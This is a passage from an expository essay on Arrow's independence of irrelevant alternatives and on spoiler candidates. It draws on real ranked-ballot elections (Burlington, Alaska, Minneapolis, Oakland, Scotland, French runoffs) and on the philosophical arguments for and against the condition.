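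Plurality voting would have done no better, since Wright would have won even though a majority preferred each of the other two to him. With only these three in the race, Kiss and Montroll would both have been spoilers, because without one of them, the other could have beaten Wright. Burlington nevertheless repealed instant-runoff voting after this election, but it was holding ranked elections again by 2023.

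### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska first used instant-runoff voting in a special election for its only US House seat, after the death of the Republican Don Young. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin.

The evidence is unusually good because Alaska publishes a cast vote record, a file of the rankings on every scanned ballot. The file omits ballots that officials counted only by hand, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022). Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, processed the file so that their totals match the official ones.

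| First choice | Ballots | Peltola next | Palin next | Begich next | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | – | 4,645 | 47,407 | 23,747 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 3,652 | – | 34,049 | 21,272 |
| Begich | 53,810 | 15,467 | 27,053 | – | 11,290 |

In Alaska's 2022 special election for the U.S. House, Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. The transfers from Begich match the official count in Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022*. In that count, 11,290 of Begich's ballots went to neither rival, including 47 on which voters had given two candidates the same rank.

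As in Burlington, the Condorcet winner, Begich, was the first of the three candidates to be eliminated. He would have beaten Peltola head-to-head by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Palin, who would have lost to either rival, was the spoiler. Without her in the race, Peltola could have won only if about 70% of the 21,272 Palin voters who ranked nobody else had preferred Peltola to Begich. Among Palin voters who did rank one of those two, 90% preferred Begich.

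Peltola also led on first choices, so plurality would have produced the same winner and the same spoiler. Changing the rule therefore did not solve the problem of two Republicans dividing their party's vote. The new rule did give Palin's supporters a way to avoid the problem, but only if they ranked Begich first. If 2,582 of the 34,049 who ranked him second had ranked him first instead, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won.

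Voters could apply the lesson three months later, when the same three candidates ran for the full term, along with a fourth who got less than 2%. Palin again finished ahead of Begich, this time by about 5,000 votes. But Peltola had gained enough support to be the Condorcet winner, and Graham-Squire and McCune found no spoiler. They take the lack of movement between Palin and Begich as a sign that few voters respond strategically, even with a recent election to guide them.

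### Two Dan Sullivans

Peltola ran for the US Senate in 2026 against the Republican incumbent, Dan S. Sullivan, and a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan. The New York Times reported in October that Democrats had recruited the teacher to take votes from the senator. The teacher, Peltola and the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee denied this, and state and federal investigations were still open after the count, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026).

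*Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026) reports certified totals of 144,486 votes for Peltola, 131,965 for Senator Sullivan and 4,765 for his namesake. Peltola had 50.14% of first choices, so there were no further rounds. She would have kept her majority if any losing candidate had withdrawn, so none of them could have been a spoiler under instant-runoff voting.

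The allegation about confused voters is a separate matter because it concerns ballots that did not record what the voter meant. The Justice Department asked a court to block certification while it investigated whether votes meant for the senator had gone to the other Sullivan, but later dropped the attempt. Even if all 4,765 votes had been mistakes, the senator would still have been 7,756 votes short.

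Those ballots also suggest that many of the votes were deliberate. In *Did the "second Dan Sullivan" affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, Hutchinson (2026) reports a count from the cast vote record in which 34% of the namesake's ballots ranked Peltola above the senator, 23% ranked the senator above Peltola, and 43% ranked neither. Hutchinson works for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, but the state's data are public, so others can repeat the count.

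The case does show how easily a candidate with little support can reach the general election. Alaska's open primary advances the top four candidates, whatever their party, and that limit does little to keep out decoys when two candidates take nine tenths of the vote. In the unofficial count from the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Summary Report* (2026), Daniel J. Sullivan came third with 3,610 votes, or 2.46%. Gerald Heikes, a Republican, came fourth with 1,641, only 27 more than the next candidate.

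In a closer race, the namesake could have changed the result under plurality. Instant-runoff voting would have eliminated him before Heikes and the two main candidates, and transferred his ballots. According to Axios figures that Hutchinson cites, groups aligned with the two main parties spent over $16.5 million in 2026 promoting independent and minor-party candidates in more than 40 congressional races. The groups aimed to draw votes from their opponents.

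Alaskans also voted that November on whether to return to party primaries and single-choice ballots. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reports that the unofficial count of 13 November was 53.52% against repeal and 46.48% in favour. *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), also from FairVote, gives the result after the complete count as 54% to 46%. The previous attempt failed by only 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (2024). The measure combined several changes, including one to campaign-finance rules, so the vote does not clearly show what Alaskans think about spoilers.

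### Third candidates in French runoffs

Recounting the ballots with one candidate removed assumes that everyone would still have voted, and with the same preferences. The economists Vincent Pons and Clémence Tricaud avoided this assumption in a 2018 study by comparing French elections with and without a third candidate in the final round.

In French parliamentary and local elections, the top two candidates from the first round qualify automatically for the second. In some past elections of this kind, a third candidate qualified only with votes from more than 12.5% of registered citizens. If 60% of registered citizens vote, that threshold is more than a fifth of the votes cast. The second round uses plurality, so a third candidate can split the vote.

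Districts where the third candidate got 12.4% should be much like those where the third candidate got 12.6%, apart from who may enter the second round. A sudden difference in results at the threshold is therefore good evidence of the effect of the third candidate's presence. Because some candidates who qualify withdraw, crossing the threshold makes a three-way race more likely but not certain, and Pons and Tricaud adjusted for this.

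They found that a third candidate substantially increased the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate, and reduced the share who voted for either of the top two. So some of the third candidate's voters would otherwise have abstained or cast a blank ballot, and others would have voted for one of the top two. The loss fell mainly on whichever of the two was ideologically closer to the third candidate. In about a fifth of the races, that candidate lost the election as a result.

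This is much stronger evidence about plurality than any single case. It shows that many voters stay with a candidate who is likely to lose, even when they have just seen each candidate's support in the first round. However, the figure applies to races near the threshold, where the third candidate already has considerable support. Many plurality elections have no third candidate with that much support, so we shouldn't expect a fifth of all plurality elections to have a spoiler.

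### How often instant-runoff voting has a spoiler

Ranked ballots make it possible to count spoilers more directly. In their 2023 survey, Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 American instant-runoff elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. They removed losing candidates from each election, singly and in groups, and checked whether the winner changed. It did in three elections, or 1.6%: Burlington, the Alaska special election, and a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis. David McCune and Jennifer Wilson had earlier found two cases in 170 elections, but 147 of those elections are also among the 182, so the two results rest largely on the same evidence.

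The Minneapolis case differs from the other two because there was no Condorcet winner. Among the last three candidates, Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab head to head by 19 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. Worlobah won the election, and Arab was the spoiler, because Gordon would have won without her. But any rule that follows the majority in two-candidate elections would have had a spoiler here, so the problem is not unique to instant-runoff voting.

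Oakland's 2022 election for a school board seat is a fourth case, though it is not among the 182. The ballots appear in Fox and Bruyns (2025), *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*.

| First choice | Ballots | Hutchinson next | Resnick next | Manigo next | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resnick | 10,015 | 3,095 | – | 3,180 | 3,740 |
| Hutchinson | 8,227 | – | 2,337 | 3,563 | 2,327 |
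| Manigo | 8,190 | 4,194 | 2,150 | – | 1,846 |

Pecolia Manigo was eliminated first, 37 votes behind Mike Hutchinson, who then beat Nick Resnick by 256. Without Resnick, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson by 48 votes. Resnick was therefore a spoiler, and this election too had a majority cycle.

Spoilers are rarer still if we include elections that someone wins outright on first choices. Graham-Squire and McCune left these out because they cannot have a spoiler under instant-runoff voting, and estimate that there were at least 100 such elections. But three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 182 elections were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 4.7%.

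The elections are not a random sample either. New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland held 120 of them, mostly for local offices. The search was also incomplete for races with many candidates. Minneapolis's 2013 mayoral election, for example, had 35 candidates, and so billions of possible groups to remove. For large fields, the program checked only single candidates and pairs, then searched again after the count had reduced the field to ten.

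Averages are also less useful for judging a close race. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that these anomalies are much more likely in close contests, and that one would matter far more in an election for a powerful office than in a council ward election. Maine, for example, uses instant-runoff voting to award its electoral votes for president.

### How the Borda count and Condorcet rules compare

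Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American ranked elections from 2004 to 2023 with five versions of the Borda count. The versions differ in how they treat ballots that leave candidates out and in how much extra weight they give to high rankings. They looked for spoilers in the 396 elections with ten or fewer candidates, where their program could test every group of losers.

| Version of the Borda count | How it awards points | Elections with a spoiler |
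|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Usual points for ranked candidates, none for the rest | 3.3% |
| Averaged | Usual points for ranked candidates; the rest share what is left equally | 4.3% |
| Exponential | Each place is worth twice the one below | 4.8% |
| Quadratic | The gaps between places grow towards the top | 5.1% |
| Modified | A voter who ranks only k candidates gives k points to the first | 9.6% |

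The exponential and quadratic versions treat missing candidates the same way as the averaged one. A 2022 election for the Alaska House of Representatives shows how a minor candidate can change the winner under these rules. Sarah Vance, a Republican, had 4,960 first choices, or 52%. Two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant, had 4,208 and 351. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, the averaged version gives Flora 20,871 points and Vance 20,778.5. Vance loses mainly because 2,118 of Flora's supporters ranked Bryant second, which put Vance two places below Flora on those ballots. Without Bryant, Vance would have won by 5,001 votes to 4,393.

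Fox and Bruyns compare these rates with the 1.6% for instant-runoff voting from Graham-Squire and McCune, but warn that the two are not directly comparable because the elections differ. The difference probably makes the Borda count look better by comparison. In 228 of the 421 elections, a candidate had a majority of first choices. These elections are included in the Borda figures but not in the 1.6%, even though instant-runoff voting cannot have a spoiler in any of them and the Borda count can, as Vance's election shows.

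The elections that Fox and Bruyns tested for spoilers include all four known instant-runoff cases, so the rate for instant-runoff voting on those ballots is at least about 1%. It could be higher, because nobody has reported a full search of the newer elections for spoilers under that method. Researchers would have to find at least nine more cases for the rate to match that of the best version of the Borda count.

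The Borda count does better than instant-runoff voting in two of these four elections. All five versions of the Borda count elect Montroll in Burlington and Begich in Alaska, without a spoiler in either election. The Borda count does well when a compromise candidate has few first choices, but it loses that advantage in ordinary elections where instant-runoff voting has no difficulty.

Condorcet rules should do better than both, because they can have a spoiler only if there is no Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how often a Condorcet winner exists.

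| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The American figure includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Only two American elections, in Minneapolis and Oakland, had no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet rule would have had a spoiler in 0.4% of them.

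The online polls come from a free website where anyone can set up a vote. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 voters and nine options, while the American elections averaged about 70,000 voters and five candidates. Two options can easily tie in such small polls, so not all of the 26% without a Condorcet winner contain cycles. Still, a club that votes online among nine options has much more reason than a state to care how a Condorcet rule handles cycles and ties.

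### Stable winners and stable rankings

All these figures concern the winner, but Arrow's IIA covers the whole social ranking. In 2020, Keith Dougherty and Jac Heckelman compared voting rules by how often each rule violates Arrow's conditions. Sana and colleagues object that this pass-or-fail approach treats small disturbances the same as large ones, and they propose scoring the size of the disturbance instead.

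To calculate it, we remove one candidate from every ballot, apply the rule again, and compare the new ranking with the old one after crossing out the same candidate. The distance between them is the number of pairs of candidates whose order has changed. We do this for each candidate in turn, including the winner. With m candidates, the score is

> σ = 1 − (total number of changed pairs) / [m(m − 1)(m − 2)/2].

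The denominator is the largest possible total, since each of the m removals leaves (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 pairs. A score of 1 means no removal changes the order of the other candidates, and a score of 0 means every removal reverses it completely. A score of 0.9 means removing a candidate reverses the order of a tenth of the remaining pairs on average.

Five candidates stood in the 2022 council election for Renfrewshire Ward 2, so there were 30 pairs to check. Sana and colleagues applied five rules to the ballots. All five ranked Cathy McEwan, the Condorcet winner, first, but the rules' scores differed widely.

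| Rule | Score | Changed pairs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 2 |
| One point for each of the top two | 0.93 | 2 |
| One point for each of the top three | 0.90 | 3 |
| Plurality | 0.80 | 6 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 8 |

Scottish councils use **single transferable vote**, a multi-winner relative of instant-runoff voting. Candidates win a seat when they reach a quota, and any votes above it transfer to other candidates. Across 1,070 Scottish elections, the Borda count scored highest more often than any of the other four rules.

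This result is consistent with the finding that the Borda count has more spoilers than instant-runoff voting, because the two results measure different things. Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60 | A C B |
| 30 | B A C |
| 10 | C A B |

A has a majority of first places, so instant-runoff voting elects A whether or not B or C withdraws, and there is no spoiler. The full instant-runoff ranking is A, B, C, because B has more first places than C. But if A withdraws, C beats B by 70 votes to 30. This reverses the order of one of the three pairs, so the score is 0.67. The Borda count gives A 160 points, C 80 and B 60, for a ranking of A, C, B. Removing any one candidate leaves the order of the other two unchanged, so the score is 1.

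So a rule can have a safe winner and an unstable order of losers. Instant-runoff voting is prone to this because it ignores the lower places on a ballot until the candidates above them are eliminated. In this example, the 60 voters who prefer C to B have no influence on which of the two finishes second. The Borda count uses every place on every ballot, which makes the order of the losers more stable but lets changes lower down affect the winner, as Vance's election shows.

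The score also weights a swap between fourth and fifth place the same as one between first and second, and it counts changes that follow from removing the winner, who by definition cannot be a spoiler. It is therefore a poor measure of the usual complaint, which is that a losing candidate changed who won. It is more relevant when the whole order matters, for example when an organisation ranks grant applications and funds as many as it can afford.

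The Scottish result also may not carry over to instant-runoff voting, because most of these elections filled three or four seats. Sana and colleagues ranked the winners in the order they reached the quota. With three seats, the quota is just over a quarter of the votes, so a candidate can rank first without facing the head-to-head final of an instant-runoff count. Voters who expect several winners may also fill in their ballots differently. Sana and colleagues note that many rank only as many candidates as there are seats.

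### What recounts leave out

Many voters rank only one or two candidates, and some election laws limit how many they can rank. Minneapolis allows three rankings, regardless of how many candidates run. In 95 of the 182 elections in Graham-Squire and McCune's survey, the winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast because too many ballots ranked neither finalist. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections where the law prevented voters from ranking every candidate, but in only 38 of the 110 where they could. The lowest share was 24.3%, in a 2010 election for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors.

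A recount treats candidates missing from a ballot as tied, although the voter may have had a clear preference between them. In Burlington and Alaska, these missing preferences would have had to be very lopsided to change the conclusion. In the two elections with cycles, however, they make it uncertain whether Arab and Resnick were spoilers. In Minneapolis, Gordon led Worlobah by 73 votes, but 1,572 of Arab's supporters ranked neither of them. In Oakland, Manigo led Hutchinson by 48 votes, and 3,740 of Resnick's supporters ranked neither. Missing preferences could also hide spoilers in close elections that appear to have none.

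Strategic voting is a bigger problem for the Borda figures than for the instant-runoff ones. The voters in these elections knew that instant-runoff voting would decide the result, and might have filled in their ballots differently under another rule. Fox and Bruyns found that in 46.6% of the elections, some group of voters could have made their favourite win under the untreated Borda count by ranking fewer candidates. That version has the lowest spoiler rate in their comparison, but if voters responded to this incentive by ranking only their favourite, it would become plurality voting.

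Recounting ballots can show what happens when a candidate is removed, but not when one is added. Al Gross, an independent, qualified for the 2022 Alaska special election and then withdrew, so the ballots don't show what would have happened if he had stayed. Other people never run because their party persuades them that they would split the vote. A plurality election with two candidates has no spoiler, but fear of one may be why only two ran. A low spoiler rate can therefore occur because a voting rule handles many candidates well or because it keeps the number of candidates small, and we can't tell which by counting spoilers.

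## Arguments for requiring the condition

Defenders of IIA mostly argue from principle. Recounts of real ballots show how often losing candidates change the winner, but not whether a voting rule should prevent it. Some of the defenders' arguments support a different condition from the one Arrow stated.

### Preferences about unavailable options

Arrow's argument from observation, in the second edition of his book, has three premises.

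1. Society has to choose among the options available to it.
2. It can observe preferences among those options, but not preferences involving unavailable ones.
3. Its choice should not depend on anything it cannot observe.

It follows that a choice among the available options should depend only on preferences among them.

Pollsters can easily ask what people think of someone who isn't running, so the claim that such opinions cannot be observed is too strong. A related argument, which does not rely on that claim, is that if opinions about absent candidates count, there is no natural limit on which candidates to include. A contest between George W. Bush and Al Gore could then depend on whether voters prefer Abraham Lincoln to George Washington.

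The political scientist Gerry Mackie accepts that Lincoln is irrelevant but objects that the argument uses "irrelevant" in two senses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point, Arrow's IIA also excludes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from the comparison of Bush and Gore. Nader, however, was on the ballot in 2000, and preferences about him were as observable as any others.

The conclusion, as with Arrow's dead candidate, requires only that officials erase absent candidates and count again. Suppose three members of a hiring committee rank the applicants A B C and two rank them B C A. The Borda count puts B first with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. If C takes another job, the committee can erase C from the ballots and recount, and A beats B by 3 to 2. Opinions of C don't affect that result, even though the Borda count violates Arrow's IIA.

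The argument is stronger if the committee keeps only its final ranking and throws away the ballots. If C then withdraws, B gets the job because of what two members thought of C. Patty and Penn (2015), in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, point out that a full ranking is useful to a group that must compare options before it knows which will be feasible. They add that groups rarely need one, since most procedures only have to produce a final choice. A committee that does need one can usually keep its ballots.

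Man and Takayama's *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem* separates ignoring unavailable options from choosing consistently across different lists of options. It considers methods that choose from every possible list, respect unanimity, ignore preferences about unavailable options, and make choices from shorter lists that are consistent with the choice from the full list. With more than three options, only a serial dictatorship meets all these requirements. The Borda count, recounted for each list, respects unanimity and ignores unavailable options, so ignoring them does not by itself force a dictatorship. The impossibility also depends on consistency between lists, which the argument from information gives no reason to require.

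It also gives no reason to discard information about available candidates. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* measures what a group loses by discarding it. In several settings, knowing how people rank additional options makes it easier to estimate which of x and y would give the group more welfare.

### Control over who stands

Another possible argument for requiring the condition is that the list of candidates on a ballot is not naturally fixed, because party committees, election officials and donors all help decide who is on it.

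1. If a losing candidate can change the winner, people who can add or remove losing candidates can sometimes choose the winner.
2. The voters should choose the winner, not the people who draw up the ballot.
3. Losing candidates should therefore be unable to change the winner.

The political scientist William Riker made manipulation an important part of his case against what he called populism, the view that elections express the will of the people. In the earlier cycle of 100 voters (40 A B C, 35 B C A and 25 C A B), an organiser can make any of the three candidates win by keeping one of the others off the ballot, even if everyone votes sincerely and officials count every vote correctly.

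A ban on spoilers would remove only part of an organiser's power to influence the result by choosing who may stand. Under plurality, A wins the three-way race, and an organiser who wants B to win must exclude A, which no condition about losing candidates prevents. Excluding a popular candidate can change the result under any reasonable rule, so laws about who may stand matter as well as the method of counting.

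The argument also supports contraction consistency more directly than Arrow's IIA. Maskin (2020), in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*, calls the prevention of vote splitting the most attractive feature of IIA. But Arrow's condition alone does not rule out spoilers. The earlier rule, which copies Ann's ballot in three-way races and Bob's in two-way races, satisfies the condition, yet an organiser could let Ann choose the winner instead of Bob by adding a third candidate.

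Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) is a reply to Riker. According to Patty and Penn, more than half of the book concerns majority cycles, and Mackie tries to refute every published claim to have found one in real politics. He argues that people live in the same world and have similar interests in it, so their preferences are rarely varied enough to produce a cycle that matters. He also denies that reason requires IIA, arguing that a voting rule can be fair and sensible without it, so a violation does not show that the result is arbitrary.

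Todd and Volić's count of American ranked elections supports Mackie's claim that cycles are rare. But it doesn't show that control over who stands is rarely worth having, because a candidate can be a spoiler under plurality even when there is no cycle, and third candidates did change results in the French runoffs.

This is a good reason to replace plurality but not to insist on IIA, because a Condorcet rule would remove most of the organiser's opportunities while still violating the condition. The case for IIA may be stronger in committees, where a chair often controls the list of options and researchers know much less about how often cycles occur.

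Mackie suggests settling any cycle that occurs with a rule such as plurality or the Borda count. Patty and Penn object that such rules can disagree, so whoever chooses the rule can decide who wins. In the 100-voter example, plurality elects A and the Borda count elects B. Adopting one rule well before the election largely answers this objection, because nobody knows then which candidate it will favour.

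### Voting insincerely

A voting rule is **strategy-proof** if no voter can get a result they prefer by submitting an insincere ballot. The argument from strategy is that a good rule should be strategy-proof, and rules that violate IIA are not, so a good rule must satisfy IIA.

The Borda count shows how a violation of independence can let a voter gain by lying. In the earlier example, with one A B C D voter and two B A C D voters, A overtook B when the first voter changed their mind and moved B to the bottom. The same voter could submit A C D B without changing their mind, and A, their favourite, would win. McLean concludes, in a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability", where I stands for the independence condition.

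Part of the link between IIA and resistance to strategic voting is easy to prove. Suppose a rule produces a social ranking without ties, satisfies IIA, and never lowers x against y because a voter has moved x above y. Suppose also that x wins when a certain voter is sincere, and let y be any candidate that voter prefers to x. If the voter submits a different ballot that still ranks y above x, then x remains above y in the social ranking by IIA. If the new ballot ranks x above y, the extra support for x cannot put y ahead. In both cases y does not win, so the voter cannot elect a candidate they prefer to x by voting insincerely.

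Gibbard showed in 1973 that any strategy-proof rule that picks a single winner and could elect any candidate yields a ranking that satisfies IIA. To compare x with y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two, and see which wins. Suppose that rearranging the lower candidates on one ballot changed the winner from x to y. A voter who prefers y would then have a reason to submit the rearranged ballot even if it was insincere, and a voter who prefers x would have a reason to submit the original. Strategy-proofness rules out both, so the comparison depends only on how voters rank x against y, as IIA requires. Arrow's theorem then implies that there is a dictator.

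The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same conclusion in work published in 1975. By the **Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem**, if voters may submit any ranking and at least three candidates can win, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof. A dictatorship is strategy-proof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else can affect the result.

This is weaker support for IIA than it may seem. Satisfying IIA does not guarantee sincerity, because a rule that always reverses one voter's ballot satisfies the condition and gives that voter an obvious reason to lie. Violating IIA does not always reward lying either, since a change on the ballots may affect only the order of the losers, which gains nothing for someone who cares only about the winner. Every rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards insincerity, so it is more useful to compare how often each rule does so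 and how much voters would need to know to exploit it. IIA is no help in that comparison because it is a pass-or-fail condition that virtually every working rule fails. McLean's word "gross" also goes beyond the theorem, which guarantees only that in at least one profile a voter could gain by being insincere.

Miller (2018), in *Reflections on Arrow's theorem and voting rules*, argues that every voting rule in real use is open to both strategy and spoilers, whereas pairwise majority avoids both except when there are cycles, which seem to be rare. This exception matters because voters can create a cycle on purpose, for example in a club that uses Black's procedure, which falls back on the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner.

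| Number of voters | Sincere ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | A B C |
| 15 | B A C |
| 40 | C B A |

B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 60 to 40, so B wins. Suppose 11 of the 45 voters who rank the candidates A, B, C submit A, C, B instead. C now beats B by 51 to 49, while A still beats C and B still beats A, which creates a cycle. A then wins on the Borda count, with 105 points to B's 104 and C's 91. The 11 voters have elected their favourite without changing their order of A and B.

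All 100 sincere rankings fit a spectrum with B in the middle, so a low rate of cycles among sincere voters would not rule out this tactic. The club could prevent the tactic here by accepting only ballots that fit the spectrum, but a public election can hardly reject a ballot because the voter's opinions are unusual. The economist Jean-Marie Blin and Satterthwaite studied strategic voting with single-peaked preferences in 1976.

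### One voter, one swap

Patty and Penn defend IIA by proving it equivalent to a condition that looks more modest, unilateral flip independence. Under this condition, if one voter swaps two neighbouring candidates on their ballot and nothing else changes, the social ranking may change only in how it orders those two candidates.

Arrow's IIA is equivalent to the condition that swapping two neighbouring candidates on one ballot never changes the social ranking of any other pair. IIA implies this condition because the swap leaves every voter's order of every other pair unchanged. To prove the reverse, take two profiles in which each voter's order of x and y is the same in both. We can turn the first profile into the second one ballot at a time, repeatedly swapping neighbours whose order differs from the second profile until the ballot matches. We never swap x and y, because their order already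 matches. If no single swap can affect the social ranking of x and y, the whole series cannot affect it either.

The Borda example takes two such swaps. The first voter goes from A B C D to A C B D and then to A C D B.

| First voter's ballot | Pair just swapped | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | – | 7 | 8 |
| A C B D | B and C | 7 | 7 |
| A C D B | B and D | 7 | 6 |

Swapping B with C should affect only the social ranking of B and C, but it also turns B's lead over A into a tie. Swapping B with D then puts A ahead of B.

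The theorem makes the condition easier to check. With three voters, three candidates and no ties on the ballots, there are 23,220 pairs of different profiles, but only 648 of them differ by a single swap of neighbouring candidates on one ballot. Bonifacio uses the same idea in the new proof of Arrow's theorem, where if voters change the order of one neighbouring pair on their ballots, the social ranking can change only in that pair.

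The theorem supports IIA only if people find the condition about single swaps more convincing than Arrow's version. In a passage that Holliday and Pacuit quote, Patty and Penn write that the theorem shows "a fundamental basis of the normative appeal of IIA". It does seem odd for one voter's change of mind about B and C to decide between A and B. But the two conditions are equivalent, so any good counterexample to one is a counterexample to the other. Holliday and Pacuit reply that a single swap can create a majority cycle.

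### Decisions by several criteria

According to Holliday and Pacuit, Patty and Penn (2019, *A defense of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives*) find the condition compelling for decisions that combine several criteria, but not for voting procedures in elections.

In a decision based on several criteria, such as a city's choice among three sites for a hospital, each criterion takes the place of a voter and provides a ranking of the options.

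| Criterion | Ranking of the sites |
|---|---|
| Cost | X Y Z |
| Safety | X Y Z |
| Travel time | Y Z X |

Suppose a city ranks three possible sites, X, Y and Z, on three criteria, including travel time. Y is better than Z on every criterion, so nobody would choose Z. The Borda count gives X and Y 4 points each. If roadworks then make Z slower to reach than X, the travel-time ranking changes from Y Z X to Y X Z, and X beats Y by 5 points to 4. The city would choose X over Y because of roadworks near Z, a site it was never going to use.

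Patty and Penn connect IIA with *incommensurability*, the absence of a common scale for weighing different values. Suppose a city ranks possible sites by cost and by safety. The Borda count treats each place as worth the same amount in both rankings. If the city has no defensible way to convert cost into safety, the number of sites ranked between X and Y should not determine how much of one is traded for the other. Comparing each pair of sites separately avoids using that number.

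The legal scholar Richard Pildes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1990 that social choice theory is misguided because people hold several values that no single scale can measure. Patty and Penn reply that Arrow's framework already assumes this, and that his theorem shows that, as a result, there may be no best option to discover. They think the decision-maker therefore has to explain both why they chose one option and why they rejected another that seems better by the same standards.

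This is the most convincing use of the condition, but it depends on how little the city knows. If the city can estimate costs in money and travel times in minutes, and can defend a rate of exchange between them, it need not rely on rankings alone. If it keeps IIA, it also has to give up one of Arrow's other requirements. Pairwise majority among the criteria, for example, can produce a cycle.

### If majority cycles never occurred

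Besides objecting to manipulation, Riker thought that Arrow's theorem made the idea of a popular will meaningless, and that the best voters could hope for was the power to remove bad officials. Critics such as Mackie reply that the theorem depends on cycles that hardly ever happen. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow’s Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that this reply fails even if cycles are that rare.

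Ingham challenges the principle that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other feasible result. Suppose first that the people prefer x to y when a majority does. Ingham imagines an election in which voters are well informed and sincere, the candidates campaign honestly, and background conditions are fair. A third of the voters rank the candidates A B C, a third B C A, and a third C A B. The Borda count is the official rule, and B wins.

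A majority prefers A to B, so the principle implies that B's election is illegitimate. It implies the same about electing A or C, because a majority prefers another candidate to each of them. Yet nobody has done anything wrong and no institution has failed. Ingham concludes that at least one result must be legitimate and that the principle is therefore false.

The improbability of the case is no defence, because the principle concerns what legitimacy requires rather than what usually happens. Philosophers routinely test moral principles on unlikely cases. The case is not bizarre either. If A is on the left, B in the centre and C on the right, voters who rank the candidates C A B like the moderate least, and surveys do find such voters. A large electorate probably contains at least one voter for each possible ranking of a few candidates, and discussion could in principle change how many voters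 hold each ranking. Ingham sees no good reason for a principle of legitimacy to apply before such a discussion but not after it.

Defenders of the principle could define the popular will differently. Ingham's reply relies on IIA. He argues that a statement that the people prefer x to y is about their attitudes to x and y, not to some other candidate. If a definition satisfies IIA, respects unanimity and gives no individual complete control, Arrow's theorem implies that the people's preferences will sometimes be intransitive.

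Ingham admits that this argument is incomplete, since preferences can be intransitive and still leave one candidate whom the people consider no worse than any other. He therefore turns to related theorems about cycles. Suppose the people prefer x to y only when at least three quarters of voters do. If four equal groups rank the candidates A B C D, B C D A, C D A B and D A B C, three quarters of voters prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, so every candidate is again worse than another. Any fixed threshold short of unanimity has the same problem once there are enough candidates.

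This argument has the most difficulty with the Borda count. If the popular will is simply the Borda ranking, some candidate always has the highest total, so no counterexample of this kind is possible. Ingham replies that this definition, which he calls "false advertising", does not really describe the popular will, because it lets the people's preference between x and y change when no individual's preference between them has changed. Donald Saari, who defends the Borda count as an account of the popular will, rejects this use of independence.

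Ingham may be right about how to define the will of the people, but he does not claim that voting rules must satisfy IIA. He insists that each application of Arrow's theorem needs its own defence of the conditions, and a voting rule serves a different purpose from a definition. Residents of a city may doubt that the will of the people exists and still need to elect a mayor.

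## The objection from strength of preference

Under Arrow's IIA, the social ranking of x and y can depend only on how each voter orders the two. Maskin objects that this discards evidence about how strongly voters prefer one to the other. His example uses percentages, but it also works for 100 voters.

| Number of voters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | x z y | x y z |
| 55 | y x z | y x z |

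In the first profile, the Borda count gives x 145 points, y 110 and z 45, so x wins. In the second, the 45 voters have moved z to last place, and y wins with 155 points to x's 145. No voter has changed how they rank x against y, so the Borda count violates Arrow's IIA.

Maskin thinks the change of winner is defensible. When 45 voters rank z between x and y, they may well strongly prefer x to y, whereas their preference may be slight when they rank y directly below x. His argument has five premises.

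1. A voting rule should be able to respond to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.
2. Society cannot measure this strength directly.
3. A voter who ranks z between x and y can be expected to have a stronger preference between x and y than a voter who does not.
4. Arrow's IIA prevents a rule from using that evidence.
5. The main reason for wanting IIA is to prevent spoilers, and a weaker condition can do that.

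He concludes that IIA is too strict and that the weaker condition should replace it.

Many people would say that intensity shouldn't count in an election, because a keen voter and a lukewarm one should have equal influence. Maskin replies that intensity is still central to welfare economics, where the options are policies, and that Arrow's framework covers welfare economics too. He thinks society cannot measure intensity directly, for the same reasons he gives against rated ballots, so rankings are the only evidence of it.

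### What a candidate in the middle reveals

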